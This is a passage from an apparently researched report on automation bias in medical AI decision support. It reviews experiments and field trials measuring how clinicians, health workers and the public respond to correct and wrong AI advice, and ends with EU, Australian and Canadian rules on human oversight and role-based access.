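An experiment with planted errors can measure c as a user's accuracy when the advice is wrong, and d as her error rate when the advice is right. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a piece of diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often.

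*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists of varying experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The published results of both experiments are detailed enough to calculate c and d. The last column shows the software accuracy above which review by that group lowers accuracy. This is the value of p at which p/(1 − p) equals c/d.

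| Users | c | d | Review lowers accuracy if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency physicians (Gaube and colleagues) | 37.8% | 24.7% | 60% |
| Radiologists (Gaube and colleagues) | 50.4% | 9.5% | 84% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 24.8% | 18.7% | 57% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 72% |

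Expertise raised c in both experiments. Unlike in the invented example, the more expert users also overrode less of the correct advice. But even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

The thresholds in the last column would not carry over to a clinic. Some of the chest X-rays had abnormalities in places where readers are known to miss them, such as behind the heart. In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who chose the neighbouring category counted as wrong, even if the difference would not have changed the patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the mammography suggestions were simulated, so the experiment did not measure responses to a working product. An error rate of 30% may also have made some readers suspicious. Both experiments supplied advice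 in every case, so they cannot separate errors caused by automation bias from errors the users would have made anyway.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how clinicians performed both alone and with software predictions. They gave 259 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can cause respiratory failure alone or together. On a set of decisions for which almost all of the software's predictions were wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time, and clinicians who saw the predictions were right 50% of the time.

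The drop was 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 10 points among physicians. This fits the idea that longer training protects users, but the researchers called the comparison exploratory and did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. Only 66 participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and about half of all participants never saw the wrong predictions.

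In *Selective Prediction*, some participants used a version of the software that withheld its doubtful predictions and told them to decide for themselves. They got 55% of the decisions right and failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% for clinicians working alone, perhaps because they took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. This suggests that withholding doubtful predictions does not fully restore users' own judgement.

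*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, also cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than their better-trained colleagues do.

### Missed findings and false alarms

Some errors are harder to catch than others, whatever the user's training. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On images where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less when using the tool.

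The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms where it had marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area when working alone, but only two did with the tool, even though it displayed three prompts. The prompts' suspicion scores were only 35% and 10%, which may have reassured the readers. A mark also gives readers a specific place to check, whereas nothing on the screen shows where the tool has missed a cancer. Medical students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had the same difficulty when the system raised no alert.

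### Experience and willingness to change one's mind

Less experienced users change their answers more readily. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists, dermatology residents and general practitioners, to diagnose pictures of skin lesions. Participants made a diagnosis on their own, then made another after seeing the software's probabilities for seven possible diagnoses. The least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, while the experts changed 14.7%.

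This form of support raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0% when its predictions were normal. To simulate faulty software, the researchers then switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. Among the 155 participants in that comparison, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%. Every experience group was vulnerable, including the experts, even though all of them had already committed to a diagnosis.

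Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar pattern among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI estimates. Experts who had more experience or were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI. Time pressure increased the experts' reliance on the AI and made the errors caused by wrong AI estimates larger, but not more frequent.

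Users can rely less on AI without getting better at catching its errors. A pathologist who gives every AI estimate less weight will resist more of the wrong ones but also benefit less from the right ones. In the model, both c and d rise.

Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at only about 7%, counting only cases in which a pathologist had been right alone and then followed a wrong AI estimate. This rate is not directly comparable with the results of the chest X-ray experiment, in which most physicians failed to correct wrong advice, because those results include every wrong diagnosis that followed wrong advice, even those the physician would have made without it.

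### Physicians advised by language models

Training in how to use AI might protect physicians from wrong advice even where clinical training does not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

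The physicians who received the unchanged recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The first group's first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without planted errors, its first choice was right about 62% of the time on the cases with planted errors.

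That is higher than the radiologists' 50% in the chest X-ray experiment, but these physicians could choose whether to look at the advice. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of them probably never saw the wrong advice. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped. Wrong advice still had a large effect on them, even though the course had covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

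A later trial tested whether warnings would help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three other kinds of language model. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

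Both groups had training in AI, so the gain most likely came from the warnings, which showed physicians where to look. Such warnings may work less well outside a trial. The researchers deliberately put errors into one model's answers, so the other models' answers had a fair chance of differing. But language models trained on similar text may share some of the mistakes they make on their own, and the traffic light would then be green when it should be red.

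Physicians can also lose accuracy by failing to use good advice. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to ChatGPT-4, diagnosed a series of cases. The median score was 76 with access and 74 without it, while the model alone scored about 92. The scoring gave credit for setting out the steps of the reasoning, so part of the gap may reflect how much the physicians wrote down. Even so, access helped them very little, either because they rejected the model's good answers or because they did not ask questions that would have produced them.

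### Whether explanations expose errors

US law excludes some decision support from regulation if a professional can review the basis for its advice. This condition protects patients only if seeing the basis helps the professional notice when the advice is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Half of those who saw AI predictions also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. The researchers used both ordinary models and deliberately biased ones, such as a model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

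The clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. It is unclear whether the heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased models, because the 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

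The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted bone had no bearing on pneumonia and infer that the model was responding to age. That takes some understanding of how image models fail, which medical training does not usually provide.

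Heatmaps also did little to improve the accuracy of a group of specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the researchers added a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant.

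Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Marking the abnormality on the X-ray improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not significant. But all the advice in this experiment was correct, so the marks could only reduce d. Explanations may make incorrect advice more convincing too, and the researchers cite earlier work in which explanations increased people's reliance on it.

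Language models can produce written explanations for their advice, which a physician can compare with what she knows. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short histories. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an older model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's own mistakes.

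Accuracy in the group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points higher than in the group working alone, 7.2 points higher than in the group shown only a diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than in the group shown the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support this conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. When the model was wrong, radiologists adopted its diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning did not make them more resistant to errors, though they accepted correct diagnoses somewhat more often when they saw it. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, 80% of the time instead of 75%. When the researchers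 restricted the analysis to cases where the model performed the same in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list still adopted it between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. This result casts doubt on the FDA's 2022 argument that users are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose critically from a list. Spitzer and colleagues think that naming five options may give the impression that no others are possible. However, the model's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the bare diagnosis and four with the reasoning, so a few persuasive mistakes could account for much of the difference between the formats.

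Rejecting a wrong diagnosis also did not guarantee finding the right one. The radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and accepted at least 90.8% of the correct ones, yet they were less accurate overall than the model alone, which was right in 80% of cases. The correct diagnoses they accepted made up at least 0.80 × 0.908, or about 73%, of all cases. Since their overall accuracy was below 80%, they found the right diagnosis in at most about 37% of the cases that the model got wrong. Sensing that a diagnosis is wrong is useful if the physician can then ask a colleague or order another test, but the experiment offered neither option.

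### Licence and seniority as predictors

A hospital deciding who may use a tool knows each person's licence, specialty and years in practice. It seldom knows their c or d, so it needs to know how well those facts predict c and d.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Some became more accurate with AI and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, but radiologists gained more when the AI's predictions were closer to the truth.

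This is consistent with the finding that very experienced mammography readers caught more errors. Yu and colleagues measured benefit, meaning how much a radiologist's accuracy changed when she used the software. An expert may correct more errors than a novice and still benefit no more, because she was already more accurate without the software.

When the researchers measured radiologists' skill and their benefit from AI on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more. Most of this apparent link came from regression to the mean. A radiologist who makes several unlucky mistakes on a set of cases will probably do better on it next time, with or without AI, and will look like a weak reader whom AI has helped. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the link was no longer significant.

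Studies of skin lesions do report larger gains for less skilled users. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), accuracy rose by 17% among clinicians with low competence, 12% among those with medium competence and 6% among the most competent. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5% but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. The generalists' specificity fell by 6.3%, so they also accepted more false alarms. The range of skill probably explains much of the conflict, since generalists and dermatologists differ far more in their skill at diagnosing skin lesions than radiologists usually differ from one another in reading chest X-rays.

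Even across a wide range of experience, seniority only roughly predicts how much an individual will gain from decision support. In the skin-lesion experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, so experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in gain. Confidence in the particular case was more informative. Experts gained 13.4% from the software when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident. A smaller study of 42 orthopaedic physicians, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found no significant difference in benefit by seniority, but it had too few participants to rule one out.

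Differences between licence types may also reflect familiarity with decision support or how closely clinicians are supervised. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 9 points among those who had. The experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, so the study cannot separate the effect of a medical degree from that of familiarity with the software. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may defer more because they usually work under supervision. If so, they could defer less after moving to a job with less supervision, even with the same licence.

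Effort and attitude also affect whether people correct wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when correcting them took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. The participants were not doing clinical work, but a well-qualified doctor may also skip a check that requires opening four papers at the end of a shift.

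In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, nothing the researchers measured about the physicians predicted who would fall for wrong advice. One reason may be that each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% caught both errors and 28% caught neither. Luck alone would put 25% in each group if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of catching each error, so there may have been very little individual difference to predict.

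To measure a particular user's c, a hospital would therefore have to plant many more errors. With only 20 planted errors, a user who catches half on average would score between about 30% and 70% on most attempts. The result would also apply only to the kind of task in the test.

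## What decision support does for less-trained users

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to wrong advice. In a clinic, the user must also examine the patient, record the findings and carry out the plan. Field trials test these steps together. Many recent trials involve language models in places with few doctors, where people with shorter training make decisions that a physician would make elsewhere.

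Good results in such a trial might support the claim that the tool narrows the gap between less and more trained users, or the claim that it makes less-trained users safe even when nobody better qualified is available to catch a mistake. A tool could prevent many of a health worker's errors and still leave too many for her to work alone.

### Clinical officers in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers have three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, and they diagnose and treat patients of all ages. AI Consult, a tool in Penda's record system, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each visit as the officer types. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell means there is advice the officer may ignore. With a red alert, the officer must read the advice before continuing but can still keep the original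 plan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics after Penda randomly gave half its officers access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had it. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

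So physicians still found a treatment error in about half of the visits in which the officer had support. Some of these may be differences of opinion, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance. Even when the tool's final assessment of the treatment was a green tick, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits.

The tool had little effect at first. Officers with access left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not display. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually, showed them how they compared with their peers and made the software faster. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. It is unclear how much of this came from the coaching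 and how much from the faster software.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinical officers. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

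Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and one clinic contributed 329 patients to the tool group and 24 to the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

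The tool improved the officers' records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the family physicians more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But there was no significant difference in how officers used antibiotics for fever or in how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

Officers also left much of the tool's good advice unused. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the reviewers considered the officer's decision whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those cases involved advice the reviewers had rated safe, so officers seem to have neglected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

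Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it were hospitalized or died. Reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that these results do not show that care was equally safe in both groups, because the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which AI Consult apparently helped. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart that she says she would have missed on any other day, and she credits the tool. But she had to recognise the sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

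### Community health workers in Nigeria

The Kenyan studies compared clinical officers with one another. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared less-trained workers with physicians who saw the same patients at two private clinics in Kano. The 21 participants were community health extension workers, who hold a three-year diploma covering outreach, prevention and basic treatment.

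Each worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan, then received feedback from a language model and could revise the plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both versions of the plan without being told which one followed the feedback. Because the workers did not treat patients, the study measured the quality of their plans but not the effect on patients.

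The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a needed drug fell from 38% to 36%, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The 64% is probably too high, because the physicians had test results and other information that the workers lacked. That extra information affected their judgments of both versions of a plan equally, so it does not explain why the feedback helped so little.

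The workers had a much better impression of the tool. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback. They said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported a model error in only 0.5%.

Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each suggestion would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have done so, while 35% would have moved the plan further away. From the published averages, workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that moved towards the physician's plan and 34% of those that moved away, so they barely distinguished helpful advice from unhelpful advice.

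The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Laboratory tests found anaemia in about 11% of the patients tested, and both the workers and the physicians had failed to order a test for most of those with anaemia. Some suggestions that departed from the physician's plan may therefore have been right. But the laboratory results did not support the tool either, since only one of the 27 anaemia tests it led workers to add was positive.

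Academic physicians who only read the notes for 59 selected patients judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of 4 points, which was not significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics may have better appreciated the long-term benefit, or the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to continue the treatment.

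The physicians who rated errors in the first Kenyan study also worked only from records. A tool that prompts an officer to write a fuller history and a tidier plan could therefore improve the officer's ratings more than it improves care. That would fit the later trial, in which notes improved clearly but patients' outcomes did not.

Studies of written answers have a similar weakness. CHW Central (2025) describes a study in which 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answered health questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate and complete, but nobody had to examine a patient or act on the advice.

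Work in South Asia is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) programme invited proposals to evaluate decision support for front-line workers in Africa and Asia. EVAH's *Research Projects* lists a randomised trial in the Indian states of Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh.

### The public judging symptoms

Patients have the least training of any users, and many already ask chatbots about their symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. In one, a student suddenly develops a severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a response on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

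Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time.

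The control group did about as well as the groups using models at choosing what to do, and better at naming a condition, with 1.76 times the odds. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Nobody was ill, so the study recorded no harm to patients, but a person who made the same mistake with real symptoms might delay going to hospital.

### Where accuracy is lost

A model can use only the patient information it receives. In a sample of 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when they received the full scenario.

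Patients often do not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions. A person with a headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, which could point to bleeding around the brain. If a model answers without asking questions, the user has to know what to volunteer. Small differences in wording also affected the answers. Two users described symptoms of this kind of bleed to the model in very similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

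Users lose more accuracy after the model replies. If models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one, users kept the right answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

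Trained workers also lose accuracy at these points. Abaluck and colleagues reran their model using the physician's description of each patient's symptoms instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's plan, but those about drugs barely changed, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem in Kano. One worker misapplied good advice. The model's advice was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient's test was in fact positive.

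Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the strongest model scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing diagnostic tests and 86.6 for initial treatment, compared with 66.9 and 61.2 for physicians. But Bean's models already scored 94.9% at naming conditions when working alone, so better medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points. To help users much more on that task, newer models would have to ask better questions and make the important part of the answer harder to miss. They may well do both, but testing a model alone does not measure either.

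Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The models' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji concludes that patients should not yet use public language models for diagnosis or triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). The study by Bean and colleagues supports that advice for the models it tested, at least for people who would otherwise search the internet. It provides less evidence about systems that conduct a full medical interview.

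### A physician at a distance

Google's AMIE is a language-model system that interviews patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, which questions the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A separate program checks each reply and removes any such advice before the patient sees it.

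After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them if needed, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. This is roughly level A2 on Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy, because the software prepares the action and a person must approve it.

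The study used 60 scenarios played by trained actors to compare the AI system with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with a group of physicians who had less than five years of independent practice. All three worked under the same ban on giving advice, and more experienced physicians reviewed all the results. The AI took better histories, wrote better notes and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group. The reviewing physicians also made better decisions when the AI had done the interview.

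The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the physicians on many measures. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the non-physicians had more years of practice on average and were more used to this kind of restricted interview. Assigning the task by professional rank would have given it to the weaker group.

The comparison probably favors the AI, because the clinicians had to work by text chat under unfamiliar restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that the study likely underestimates what clinicians can do. Physician review also has limits. A physician who is not in the room can read the transcript and notice a question the AI failed to ask, but she cannot feel the patient's abdomen or see that he looks sicker than he says. One of the system's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care, and a reviewer would have had to notice the omission herself.

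The AI in this study replaced a less-trained clinician, so the results do not show how much a nurse practitioner would improve with the AI's help.

AMIE has since been tried with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, so the study did not test having a physician approve all advice first. A physician watched every conversation live, could stop it, and afterwards corrected any errors she noticed.

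No physician had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also a relatively low-risk group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English.

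AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's record eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so the study does not show how well they would have done without them.

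### Support with and without backup

Evidence is mixed on whether decision support narrows the gap between less-trained and more-trained users. Penda's clinical officers made fewer errors by physicians' standards, which suggests some narrowing if physicians would have gained less from the same tool. In Kano, where researchers compared workers and physicians directly, the gap hardly changed. Lay users with a language model were worse at naming conditions than people without one. The tools, tasks and users differed too much to say why Penda's results were better, but Penda's tool ran automatically and Penda's managers worked hard to get officers to use it.

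None of these studies shows that a less-trained user is safe without backup, because none measured patient outcomes without it. Penda's randomised trial excluded people who needed emergency care, and the officers could refer patients elsewhere. The workers in Kano said they would normally have sent 77% of their patients to a physician, and in the study a physician treated every patient.

To support the stronger claim, a trial would have to compare the care assisted workers give without a physician with the care patients get when a physician is available. Researchers would need to decide in advance how much extra harm would be unacceptable and enrol enough patients to rule it out. That would take a much larger trial than the one in Kenya, because deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care.

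PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a plan to test a voice assistant that would advise Nigerian community health extension workers without requiring a physician to be available by phone. Where no physician can be reached, even a small reduction in errors could justify using the assistant. However, these trials do not justify replacing a physician who is already on call with the assistant.

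## How access is restricted by role in law and in hospitals

A trial can place a physician behind every less-trained user. In ordinary care, that backup depends on laws, licences and the settings of the hospital's software. A role-based restriction limits a tool, or acting on its advice, to people in certain professional roles. It can control four different things:

- Who sees the advice. Australia exempts some decision support from its device register only if the recommendations go to a health professional.
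- Who may act on it. Under SB 1188, a Texas law of 2025, a practitioner may use AI to help with a diagnosis only if she is acting within the scope of her licence.
- Who must approve the action. In the first phase of a Utah pilot, a physician has to approve each prescription renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- Which decisions software may not make. In California, an insurer's software may not refuse to cover care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary.

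A rule about one of these often does not cover the others. A hospital can show a sepsis warning to every nurse on a ward and still let only prescribers order antibiotics. Hiding a dosing tool from nurses does not prevent a nurse from giving a wrong dose that a doctor took from the tool.

### European duties on human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both the maker of a high-risk AI system and the organisation that uses it. The Act classes most decision support that counts as a medical device in the EU as high-risk, because an outside body has to assess it before sale.

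Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the person overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that the overseer be able to stay aware of it.

Article 26 requires the organisation, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It names no profession or specialty. A ward nurse who knows her patient well and has learned how a sepsis model works would not meet these terms alone if she lacked the authority to cancel a test that the system has ordered. Nor would a senior surgeon who has that authority but has had no training on the model.

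These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to Cooley. The date for a separate list of high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a maker lawfully sold a type and model before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after its design changes significantly. A private hospital that buys a sepsis model in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 26 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

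The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit some duties where product law already gives equal protection. For medical devices, the Commission may limit the maker's design duty under Article 14, but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to choose competent overseers. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they work with, taking account of each person's education and experience. This duty is weaker than the original one, which required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff understood AI sufficiently. Organisations now need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that offers a suitable course but never tests anyone could probably comply.

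### Australia and Canada

Australia's exemption dates from February 2021 and has three conditions. The software must not directly process a medical image or a signal from another device. Its only purpose must be to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional, and its maker must not intend it to replace that professional's judgement about an individual patient.

Exempt software is still a medical device in Australia. The maker does not have to enter it in the national register, but must notify the regulator, meet the basic safety principles and report serious problems. In the US, by contrast, software that meets the law's four criteria is not a medical device.

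Canada ties its exclusion to professionals more loosely, since the user need not be one. Under Health Canada's 2019 guidance on medical software, excluded software may support a health care professional, a patient or a family caregiver in making a decision. As in Australia, the maker must not intend it to replace a professional's clinical judgement, and it must not analyse images or device signals.

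A version of the chemotherapy ranking written for patients would not qualify for the Australian exemption, because its reader is not a health professional. In Canada, it might qualify if the maker presented it as preparation for a talk with an oncologist, who would still choose the treatment.

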